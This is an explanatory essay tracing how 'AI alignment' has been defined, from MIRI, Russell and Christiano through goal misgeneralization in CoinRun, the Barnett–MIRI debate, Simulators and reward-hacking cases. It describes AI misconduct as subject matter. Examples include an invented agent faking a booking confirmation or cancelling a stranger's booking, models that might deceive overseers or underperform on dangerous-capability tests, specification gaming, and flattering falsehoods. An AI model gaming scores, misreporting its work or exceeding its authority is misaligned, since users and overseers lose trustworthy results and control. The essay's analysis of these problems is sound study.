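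This definition excludes precautions such as locking an AI in a secure box, because a box doesn't change what the AI is trying to do. MIRI used the word more broadly. A staff member later recalled that the institute wanted researchers to aim for good outcomes by whatever technical means worked, including confinement and limits on an AI's abilities. But its 2014 agenda had defined an aligned system by the system's goals, so MIRI's usage was not entirely consistent.

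Russell used "alignment" to mean matching a machine's values to humanity's, though he never used the word consistently and later preferred to write about "provably beneficial AI" and the problem of control. OpenAI's use in 2022 was closer to everyday product design. In a passage of the InstructGPT paper that Jha and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that language models can produce answers that are "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user", and that the models are therefore not aligned with their users.

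An invented case shows how much these definitions differ. A landlord orders an AI assistant to tell his tenants that a new law requires them to leave by Friday. He knows there is no such law. The assistant writes a convincing letter, and the tenants leave. The table shows whether the assistant counts as aligned under each definition, in this case and in three variations.

| "Aligned" means | It sends the letter | It refuses | It tries to send the letter, but a filter blocks it | The landlord sincerely believes in the law, and the assistant knows better but sends the letter without telling him |
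|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes (MIRI) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human values (Russell) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trying to do what the operator wants (Christiano) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Following the user's instructions (a common reading of InstructGPT) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last column is based on the assumption that the landlord would rather keep the tenants than break the law. An assistant trying to do what he wanted would have told him, but one that merely followed instructions would have had no reason to.

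The table also simplifies each definition. OpenAI's paper listed untruthful answers as a failure of alignment, which is a reason to count the false letter against the assistant. How MIRI's definition applies to the letter depends on the year, because in July 2016 MIRI spoke of aligning a system with its operators' interests, and the landlord is the operator. If the landlord resembles Fred, who wanted to kill a man but hoped to become someone who hated nobody, a refusal might serve the landlord's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word.

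Christiano's definition also covers two assistants that act the same way for different reasons. One might send the letter because it shares the landlord's wishes, and the other because he pays it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that both are trying to do what the operator wants. The difference would matter if the tenants offered to pay more, because the paid assistant might then act for them instead.

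### How much does good intent leave out?

Shah defended Christiano's definition as a useful way to divide the work. Researchers would first work out how to make an AI try to help, then how to make it competent enough to succeed. He and Christiano thought the first part was more urgent. The definition also resembles the idea behind Russell's assistance games, in which a robot learns about a person in order to serve them, but it doesn't require assuming that the person has one fixed reward function.

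One critic asked whether a machine would still count as aligned if it had tried to learn people's wishes by inverse reinforcement learning but inferred an entirely wrong reward function. It could be trying to do what its user wants and be mistaken, or it could be pursuing something else. The example of the apples and oranges doesn't settle this, because everyone already knows what a human assistant is trying to do. Christiano admitted that his definition was very imprecise and that "what H wants" was even harder to pin down than "trying". He expected a more exact concept to emerge as research progressed.

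Another critic accepted the division but thought it put some urgent problems on the wrong side. A helpful AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or offer them temptations as hard to resist as a better version of social media. It might also answer a sincere request for moral advice with a persuasive but wrong argument. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it ought to help people understand their values. The critic agreed but said that helping them would be much harder.

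The critic has the stronger argument, at least for very persuasive machines. An AI that wants to avoid doing harm can ask its user before acting, but the user's answer is a poor safeguard if the way the AI explains the choice has already changed the user's mind. Good intent is still useful, because an AI that is trying to help will at least look for this problem, unlike one that is trying to win the argument.

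Christiano was calling his version "intent alignment" by December 2021, when he spoke on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research. By then, the staff member at MIRI had begun to contrast it with "outcome alignment" and had given up hope of agreement on what plain "alignment" means. Adding a qualifier was a sensible compromise among specialists, but people outside the field continued to see the word without one.

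Some people wanted to replace the term "alignment" with "AI safety". One Effective Altruism Forum writer argued that people disagree too much about ethics to align an AI with any one theory, and that their real goal is to keep control of their future. A commenter asked whether an AI that was certain never to conquer humanity, but killed thousands of people a year, would count as safe. The commenter also noted that a picture generator that draws a hand with six fingers is misaligned, in a sense, but harms nobody.

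In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple rule that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find the rule appealing and regret that many researchers define the field by catastrophic risk. The rule would cover both the tenants' eviction and human extinction, so it is useful for deciding who may attend a conference, but it gives no guidance when preventing one harm makes the other more likely.

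### When one kind of alignment sets back another

In their 2026 conference paper, Jha and colleagues argue that this happens within alignment research itself. They distinguish three ideals by asking what researchers are trying to align, and with what:

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | An AI's measurable behaviour on particular jobs | Its developers' intentions |
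| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in use, together with their social setting | A moral standard from outside |
| Takeover Avoidance | Whatever a very advanced AI is optimising for | Aims that do not lead it to seize control |

The landlord's letter is a success for Task Reliability. One false letter isn't a social trend, but if thousands of landlords used the same assistant to write such letters, that would be a clear failure of Social Judiciousness. The letter is weak evidence about Takeover Avoidance, because an assistant might obey the landlord for years whether or not it had larger plans.

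Their main example of a conflict is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things with confidence. People worried about misinformation want to reduce it, but those worried about an AI takeover may object unless developers add specific countermeasures. This is because a system with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, may be better at deceiving its overseers and could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

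Other conflicts can arise too. A developer who trains a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive may please users while teaching the model to hide its intentions. A recommendation system that maximises clicks does what its developers wanted, even if it makes people addicted or politically hostile. A chatbot that corrects its users' false beliefs is less likely to flatter them into believing pseudoscience, but Jha and colleagues note that it also gives its developer more power to override their views.

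They consider the reply that these conflicts are rare in practice. Removing harmful material from a model's training data, for instance, could help prevent social harms and takeover without much loss of performance on ordinary tasks, and outside evaluations could serve all three ideals. They answer that an evaluation may still test the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" but does not separate the three ideals, so an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the real worry is racial bias.

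This shows that conflicts are possible, but not that they are common or large. Jha and colleagues propose measuring how often reducing hallucination increases the ability to scheme, so the frequency of their best example is still unknown. They also go too far when they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. Stronger armour makes a van slower, but a van can still be fast and well protected. Similarly, a change that serves one ideal at another's expense doesn't prove that no system could satisfy both.

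Jha and colleagues are more convincing about the problems caused by using one word for all three. If a company announces that its new model is "more aligned", a regulator cannot tell whether the model makes fewer mistakes, does less damage to society or is less likely to seek power. They want researchers to state which system they are aligning and with what, and want conferences to use different reviewers for different kinds of alignment. They cite a citation analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly cite their own side.

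### Whose wish?

The genie metaphor makes the question "aligned with whom?" easy to overlook. In "The Monkey's Paw", the father makes the wish, the son dies, and the story moves on to the next wish. The user of the Outcome Pump enters a measure that may destroy a building with other people inside, but Yudkowsky never describes the neighbours. Each story has one person who wants something and a device that delivers it, so the obvious lesson is that the device should understand that person better. But even an assistant that understood the landlord perfectly would leave his tenants no better off.

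Replying to the conference announcement about aligning AI systems with human values, a commenter on Language Log wrote that the people who deploy the systems are the ones who need aligning. An Effective Altruism Forum user objected that human values produced war and slavery, and that people still make billions of animals suffer before killing them each year. This user doubts that putting better people in charge would help much.

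Older meanings of the word take more account of other people. A linguist writing on Language Log discusses "Aligning actions", a 1976 article by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt about what people say when a situation becomes awkward. Someone who arrives late might apologize, blame the train or say they are not usually late. Such remarks help people fit their behaviour together, and they also repair the gap between what someone has done and what their culture expects. The linguist thought this second meaning was exactly the one now used for AI.

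The sociologists' meaning is close to the one used in AI, but the people they describe negotiate expectations as well as changing their behaviour. A guest with a good excuse, for example, can persuade a host that lateness doesn't matter. Engineers who align a system usually take the target as given and change only the system. An assistant that talked its user into wanting something else would be aligned in the sociologists' sense, but it would alarm most AI researchers.

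The fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons has a more useful precedent, because its sense of "alignment" allows a creature to be perfectly aligned and still be on the other side. According to a reader of the same post, the game took the word from an earlier one called Chainmail, in which armies of Law fought armies of Chaos and a creature's alignment was the side it would fight for. Nobody has shown that this usage influenced MIRI or Russell.

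Some people who work on alignment have considered the question. Wiener feared that a small group would use a governing machine to control everyone else, and Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition to include all of humanity. According to the MIRI staff member who explained the institute's terminology, Yudkowsky also objected to the narrower definition of alignment as only doing what a particular person wants, because he feared it would lead idealistic young people to conclude that the field was about making AI useful to the powerful. The criticism therefore applies more fairly to the metaphor than to everything written by people who used it.

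MIRI's plan to have a limited AI stop other AIs from destroying the world nevertheless drew the same criticism. A LessWrong reader called it "a superintelligent weapon system" under another name, because it meant imposing one group's will on others by force. The staff member replied that he had imagined something gentler. The AI would help people build working copies of human brains in computers, and those copies would finish the job, ideally by persuasion. The plan therefore need not involve an attack, but his reply leaves open who would choose the people whose brains were copied.

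Christiano deliberately kept questions like this out of his definition. He wanted a term for the problem of getting an AI to try to help, so that people could discuss it separately from working out what humans want. This separation makes practical sense because it matters little who owns a machine if nobody can direct it. But it protects the tenants only if somebody also works on the rest, for example by making it illegal to send such letters and holding the assistant's maker responsible. Otherwise, a better method of aligning an AI with its operator could make the AI more useful to a dishonest landlord.

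### Studies of the community behind the word

Two articles in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the internet research journal *First Monday*, examined the people who had made these ideas influential. The articles covered the whole field of AI safety, including its funding, rather than only the word "alignment".

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the field's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions to learn how its community forms and sustains itself. They argue that people interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) have merged into "one coherent 'epistemic community'", meaning a group with shared values and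 shared ways of producing knowledge.

Their introduction follows an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joins online discussions, takes a job building language models and then notices that the same community is influencing governments. In 2022 a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, gave grants to many people and organizations in the field, before FTX went bankrupt. Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had accepted such money to avoid teaching for a term, without asking what project it was for.

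This kind of study is good for showing how newcomers meet an idea and why they stay, but less so for showing how much of AI safety the community accounts for, because Ahmed and colleagues described one group in detail and left parallel groups for others to study. The community's boundary also seems to have been loose. A professor who takes a grant to avoid teaching may share very few of the funder's beliefs, and Ahmed met people in effective altruism clothing who told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

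*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of 17 interviews with people in the field, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked what an AI catastrophe would look like, which research would do most to prevent one and what mistakes the community had made. He also asked people not to defer to others' views, which would tend to bring out differences. A community can share its methods while disagreeing about its conclusions, as economists do, so the interviews challenge the word "coherent" more than the study as a whole. Ahmed has since conducted interviews of her own, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk on her preliminary findings.

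The other article, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, was more accusatory. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, spells it out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements expect technology to transform humanity, and the rationalists include the people who gathered around LessWrong. The article, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Its title pairs eugenics with the promise of utopia.

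Their evidence is mostly historical. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had belonged to this movement before they started the company, and that effective altruism and transhumanism had heavily influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres thinks profit explains at most half of what these companies do, and that almost nobody would be talking about AGI today without the ideologies. Torres spent ten years in the movement, much of it working on AI safety, and so knows it well but also has a personal history with the people being criticized.

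The claim about founders is stronger because it concerns what particular people read and whom they knew. The claim about AGI is much harder to test. As Jha and colleagues note, Alan Turing was already discussing in 1951 machines that might outstrip human powers and take control, and Wiener had first used the genie metaphor two years earlier, both long before LessWrong existed. The ideologies may well explain why certain companies started when they did, but someone else might have started similar ones later for money.

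The origin of a warning also does not determine whether it is correct. If a literal optimiser would dry out a town to run a factory, it would do so whether or not the person who predicted it was a longtermist. Tracing the prediction's origin can still be useful, since it may explain why some dangers attracted grants and researchers while others did not. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to these movements spent $10 million a year on placing fellows in the US Congress, and asked how many other views that left room for.

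Metcalf and Burrell also described how they put the issue together. Reviewers elsewhere had told several of their contributors that their papers were too negative about a community or generalized too much, and the editors thought this showed a reluctance to name power. So they set up a more supportive process in which contributors reviewed each other's work. That probably let through good papers that a computing conference would have rejected for their politics. But an author who has been told that a paper generalizes too much needs to hear from a reader who still thinks so, and the other contributors were less likely to think so.

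Researchers more sympathetic to the field have made a related complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside universities, and so escaped some academic habits but perhaps lost some academic strengths. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind arguments about existential risk. They want regulators to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build AI into institutions, since any future AI will develop from those arrangements.

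Burrell told Hendrix that people should instead build a tool for one purpose, such as diagnosing a disease, because it is much easier to understand and control than a machine meant to answer every question. Eric, the reader who objected to the Outcome Pump in 2007, had said much the same about how people design technology. MIRI's writers also wanted to limit the tasks given to AI, but they had in mind a machine powerful enough to change the world. The disagreement is largely about whether companies will settle for single-purpose tools, and by 2026 the largest companies were openly building general systems.

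## Learned goals and models that understand requests, 2019–2025

In the wish stories, the wish-granter always receives the wish. The monkey's paw acts on the father's request for £200, and the Outcome Pump acts on the distance its user entered. Instead of entering a goal, developers of modern AI score a neural network's behaviour and use an algorithm to adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write the scoring rule into the network itself, so the network can score well throughout training without having the goal they intended.

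Evan Hubinger and his colleagues named the inner alignment problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They were worried about "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that themselves search for outcomes that score high on some measure of their own. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system's own goals match that objective. A genie that received a perfect wish but pursued something else would fail only at inner alignment.

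Hubinger and his colleagues called their work "still only speculative", and their conclusions depended on how often training produces mesa-optimizers. If it almost never does, inner alignment is not a concern. If it often does and nobody can prevent it, developers have to solve both inner and outer alignment. If they can prevent it, they might do better to build systems that are not optimizers, since such systems might not pursue an objective to a harmful extreme.

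### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

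The reward function was correct, because it rewarded the agent for getting the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that pursued the coin and one that just went right would have earned the same reward, so training did not favour either.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage might come entirely from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

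For a better test of whether an agent ignored the coin, Langosco and his colleagues measured how often it would have run into the coin if the coin had been invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level missed it less often than this comparison predicted. So the agents had apparently learned a weak interest in coins along with a much stronger tendency to go right. Neither is necessarily a goal in Hubinger's sense, because an agent can run to the right out of habit, without searching for anything.

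*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tested a simple remedy. It repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Moving the coin in only a few levels may be too weak a signal, though. If 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and an agent that only went right found 55% of those coins, it would lose less than 1% of its reward by ignoring coins.

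The example also makes the line between outer and inner alignment look less sharp. A programmer who had mistakenly rewarded agents for reaching the wall could have produced the same agent, because both rules gave the same rewards in the training levels. Yudkowsky described much the same difficulty in 2008 with his story of the network that learned to recognize cloudy weather instead of tanks. He has since said that he does not see a clear division between outer and inner alignment.

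### The argument of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on the difference between what developers train for and what they get. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had children but still produced people who use contraception. They expect training to produce an AI with drives that earned good scores in training but lead to different behaviour once the AI is much more capable.

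The book's website includes the question *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* According to the answer, human concepts might get mixed up with whatever drives an AI, and some loosely related drives might even survive in a superintelligence, but this would not be enough because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". This applies the 2009 argument that value is fragile to goals that are learned rather than written by people.

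The book's argument is more pessimistic than the genie metaphor. The Outcome Pump would have saved the mother if the user had managed to describe a proper rescue, but the book argues that even a perfect description would not help, because nobody knows how to make a trained system adopt it. Soares has written elsewhere that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than choosing the goal.

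CoinRun supports the first step of this argument because it shows that a system can do well in training and pursue something else afterwards. It gives less support to the conclusion, because researchers fixed the agent once they knew what to vary in training. The book's argument requires a difference between training and use that developers cannot include in training. A plausible candidate is the moment when an AI could defeat any attempt to correct it. Developers can simulate that moment, but an AI clever enough to exploit it might also recognize the simulation.

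One LessWrong reader objected that animal breeding would be a better comparison than natural selection, since developers can shape training deliberately, and that breeding suggests a much more tentative conclusion. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that mostly like people. But they could inspect each generation, and dogs never became smarter than their breeders, so the comparison is most reassuring about systems that people can still check.

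### Barnett's argument

Language models made the genie metaphor seem too pessimistic, although the problem of inner alignment had made it seem too optimistic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually responded sensibly to ordinary requests. A person who asked it how to get their mother out of a burning building would not expect it to suggest blowing up the gas main. Some people concluded that language models were already fairly safe genies and that MIRI had been wrong.

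Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful version of this criticism. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. He claimed that MIRI had treated specifying those values as a hard problem in its own right, and that it was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested. His argument separates three things that people often confuse:

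| | Meaning | MIRI's earlier view, according to Barnett | GPT-4, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The AI knows what people value | Not the hard part | Has it |
| Specification | People have a function they can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would | Hard | Close to providing it |
| Caring | The AI tries to bring about what the function rates highly | Hard | Not established |

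An AI that understands what people value might still lie about it or stay silent, so understanding alone is not enough to specify those values. GPT-4 answered when people asked whether an outcome was good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected developers would soon be able to use a similar model to judge outcomes for another AI. This would give the other AI judgements worth caring about, but would not make it care about them.

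Barnett cited several pieces of evidence about MIRI's earlier view. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky explained why alignment was hard by telling a story about programmers who gave an AI the wrong utility function. In a paper from the same year, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2017, Soares said of Mickey Mouse's broom, which floods the workshop while filling a cauldron, that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

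Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that ability. Earlier writing gives his guess some support. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger's argument in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" also assumed that programmers must fix a machine's goal before it can understand them. GPT-4 could understand language but was nowhere near able to control Earth's destiny.

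### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting something into an AI's preferences, which was much harder than getting it into its predictions. Complexity mattered because developers had no reliable way to put even a simple goal into an AI, and a complicated one would be harder still. He compared the progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

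This is a good answer to people who thought MIRI had expected stupid machines, but Barnett was not one of them. After Barnett clarified what he meant, Bensinger replied more directly that he did not think MIRI had ever regarded a function people could consult as an important part of the problem, and that he did not expect such a function to solve much of it.

Langosco made a similar objection. He quoted the 2007 post, in which a safe genie must share the wisher's values, and argued that anything that does not help make an AI care cannot solve the problem the post describes. He added that people could always have tried to specify values by pointing at a human being, so being able to point at a language model that was almost as good was little evidence of how hard the problem was. Another reader said that a program that phones a random number and asks whoever answers what is good would also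 be short, but nobody would think it had solved alignment.

The comparison with the phone call misses that a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can judge a million results a day during training. Barnett proposed using a language model to score an AI's behaviour, much as OpenAI used its reward model. But the model's answers would still have to reach the AI through some physical signal, and Yudkowsky argued that the AI might try to control that signal, as it might a reward button.

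Soares instead thought the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that stay good when a powerful machine optimizes for them, which an ordinary person cannot do by answering moral questions. Suppose a judge rates a million plans. It gives 10 points to 100 excellent plans, mistakenly gives 11 points to ten terrible ones, and correctly rates all the others below 10. The judge would look almost perfect on a random sample, because it is wrong about only one plan in 100,000. But a machine that searches all the plans for the highest score will always choose a terrible one. If it chose at random from the 110 highest-rated plans, as a quantilizer would, it would choose a terrible one about 9% of the time.

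So even if a language model judged everyday outcomes as well as a person does, maximizing its judgements could still be dangerous. Barnett accepted that optimizing human-level judgements to an extreme might cause strange failures, and that people would still need to supervise superintelligent systems. He thought many well-behaved, roughly human-level AIs would help them do that. Barnett and Soares were partly discussing different systems, since Barnett was concerned about those that people might soon build and Soares about those that might come after.

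### The 2007 post and MIRI's later texts

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", saying that people were misrepresenting the post as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He said the post's example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values. He added that this complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects what people would have to get a superintelligence to want, not what it could understand.

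Some of the original wording supports him. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story can hardly be about how well a clever machine would understand a wish. It concludes that a safe genie must "share the same values that led you to make the wish", which concerns what the genie wants. Bensinger also pointed out that a pump that could hold a conversation would still need the right content in its goal.

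But most of the post is about how hard it is to describe what the user wants. Yudkowsky tells the user, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." He measures the complexity of value by the judgements of one ordinary brain, not those of an ideal philosopher, so Barnett had reason to think that human-level judgement would meet the post's standard. If a device could use a model that made those judgements, the user would not need to list exceptions about walls and gas mains.

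The remark that the example is not literally about an AI is true but easy to misread, because the pump illustrates a problem Yudkowsky expected people to have with AI. The post describes what genies might do at higher levels of power and intelligence. Later that month, in a post that linked to it, he wrote of people going astray "when they wish to the genie of an imagined AI". One reader complained that such remarks made the post seem narrower and duller than it was, and argued that someone who had just read it knew what it said better than someone relying on memories from 2008.

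Both sides can also find some support in MIRI's later texts. A 2017 version of its technical agenda says that making a system clever enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because its makers must also build it to pursue them. Yudkowsky later said MIRI had always believed this. However, the agenda's next paragraph calls writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It then suggests that machines could learn values from data, as they learn to recognize cats.

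Language models did learn much of this from data. MIRI had therefore named the approach that worked, but had not predicted how well it would work before machines became dangerous. Barnett read MIRI's statements about how hard it was to specify values as a forecast. The 2017 agenda only partly supports his reading, because it called writing the values by hand nearly impossible but said much less about how hard they would be to learn.

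Barnett's best evidence is Arbital's page on fully updated deference, which says that a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns people's true intended values "probably solves the whole problem". That is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's view that MIRI never considered such a function important. But Arbital's function would have to return value "in all its glory", and GPT-4's opinions about everyday dilemmas are much less than that. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had elsewhere set a far lower standard for alignment, an AI that does not kill literally everyone. An AI with imperfect values could meet this standard if its actions were limited, but might not if it optimized those values without limits.

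Both sides conceded some points. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism, that an AI might grow up with almost no exposure to humanity, does not apply to language models. He also thought learning values would not be especially hard if developers could correctly point an AI at people and tell it to defer to what those people value. Barnett accepted that inner alignment remained unsolved, and a year later he said his careless wording had made him easy to misread.

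Barnett's historical claim holds for MIRI's writing up to 2017, which described both specifying values and making an AI care about them as real difficulties. Yudkowsky correctly notes that MIRI did not expect a superintelligence to be confused about what people want, but this does not answer Barnett, who had put the same disclaimer at the top of his own post.

### Does a helpful model care?

Barnett later restated his point without relying on what MIRI had said. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to receive a specific goal and follow it rigidly to an extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. He stressed that he was describing what the models do and not just what they understand, so he thought that saying the genie knows but doesn't care did not answer his point.

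Some readers asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. One argued that people also learn morality partly by predicting how others will react, and then let those predictions guide them. Another was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but wanted them to care robustly, with no competing aims and with values that they would apply correctly in new situations and keep under much stronger optimization. This reader would have been more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.

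How a model will behave in situations outside its training is a more useful question than whether it "really" cares. GPT-4's good answers are evidence that it will answer well in similar conversations, which is what most of its users need. They are weaker evidence about situations that training never included. If the coin in a game is always at the right end of the level during training, an agent that learned to go right behaves the same as one that learned to seek the coin, until somebody moves the coin.

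### Simulators

In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a writer called janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong, arguing that the older categories of AI did not fit language models. According to *Janus' Simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus thought that GPT, OpenAI's series of text predictors, was not an oracle, a genie or an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions. Janus also thought that Bostrom's category of a tool did not capture what was distinctive about GPT.

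A text predictor estimates what is likely to come next in a document. A program can generate text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, and characters in that text may speak, plan and lie. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. An oracle asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would try to find one, but a simulator that has learned from medical textbooks will write what a textbook would probably say about a cure. It can also write the part of a genie, an honest doctor or a murderer without having any of their goals.

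This removes the assumption that the machine has one fixed goal, but it does not make the machine weak. Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a document lists a large number followed by its two prime factors, the writer could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model that predicts the factors has to find them. Another reader warned that people cannot work out how a particular model will behave from the fact that GPT is called a simulator, and have to test the model to find out.

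Hubinger later wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training a model only to predict still produced predictors rather than agents, even as models grew much larger. He lowered his estimate of the chance that such training would produce a misaligned agent from 5–10% to 1–5%. He said the main inner alignment problem in practice had been misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a bad character. A commenter expected this problem to stay manageable, because the characters come from human writing and are no smarter than the people in it.

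Companies do not stop at prediction, however. They train their models to act as a helpful assistant, often with reinforcement learning, and later to complete long tasks using software tools. Janus discussed how this might change a simulator in the comments. Training can include a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. If β is the weight of that penalty and training runs until it reaches the best possible result, then:

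new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

The formula has the same form as the Outcome Pump's, but the prior probabilities come from human writing instead of the physics of a fire. People rarely suggest blowing up a building to rescue someone, so the model starts with a low probability of suggesting it. But when β is small, a higher reward can outweigh a low starting probability. In an invented example, the original model gives an accurate answer 99% of the time and a flattering falsehood 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.1.

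| Weight of the penalty, β | Accurate answer | Flattering falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

At a weight of 1, the result is still a simulator, updated on one more piece of evidence. Janus noted that Anthropic, another AI company, had used a weight of 0.001 in one paper, equivalent to counting the same evidence a thousand times. The effect of a given weight depends on the size of the scores, and developers usually stop training long before the model reaches the best possible result. Real models therefore don't necessarily behave as the last row describes.

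Agency can also come from the software around a model. One commenter argued that a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out its suggestions might have goals that the model alone lacks. By either route, a company can turn a text predictor into something that accepts an order, works on it and waits for the next one, which is what Bostrom meant by a genie. "Simulators" therefore describes the original text predictor better than the product built from it. The more training rewards results over likely text, the less the model's origin in human writing protects its users from a badly chosen score. Even then, the model may not be pursuing the score, because it could have learned another goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

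## Do trained systems behave like genies? Evidence from 2016 to 2026

People tend to call an AI system a genie whenever it carries out an order and they regret the result. The comparison covers at least four failures with different causes and remedies.

In an invented example, a woman asks an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) to book "a table for four" on Friday. A program scores the agent by checking whether a booking confirmation appears in a folder.

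| Failure | What the agent does | Its honest answer if asked whether she wanted this | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the request | Books a table at four o'clock | Yes | Clearer wording |
| It knew what she meant and pursued the score | Puts a fake confirmation in the folder | No | A change in what earns the score |
| It did the task but exceeded its authority | Cancels a stranger's booking to free a table | Yes to the table, no to the cancellation | A clear limit, or a duty to ask first |
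| It was not able enough | Cannot work the restaurant's website | No | Better tools or an easier task |

The 2013 argument about a genie that knows what people mean but doesn't care applies to the fake confirmation but has little to do with the other three.

Asking the agent is the easiest way to tell these failures apart, but an agent that faked a confirmation might also lie about it. It might also answer correctly but not use that knowledge while working. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, cites research in which models recognized a command as dangerous when asked directly, but still took risky actions during tasks. A better test is to change the wording, scoring or difficulty and see whether the behaviour changes too.

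### Boats, claws and goblins

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game. The agent drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind included this example in an article on specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task.

Rogero (2026) repeats two more of their examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview published by MIRI. A simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the human judge. A simulated body used a bug in the simulator to slide along the ground and never learned to walk.

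The boat agent was given a score to maximize rather than a request, and it had no concept of a race. It could neither misread its designers nor knowingly ignore them, so it fits none of the four rows. It is closer to Wiener's bottle factory. These examples, like the evolved circuit that worked as a radio, are weak evidence about systems that understand language. We also can't tell from a collection of failures how often they happen.

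Similar accidents still occur with language models. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. It had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and this model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used their answers to train new models. Nobody had asked for these mentions, and the models could have picked up the habit without knowing that it raised their scores.

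### Do clearer instructions help?

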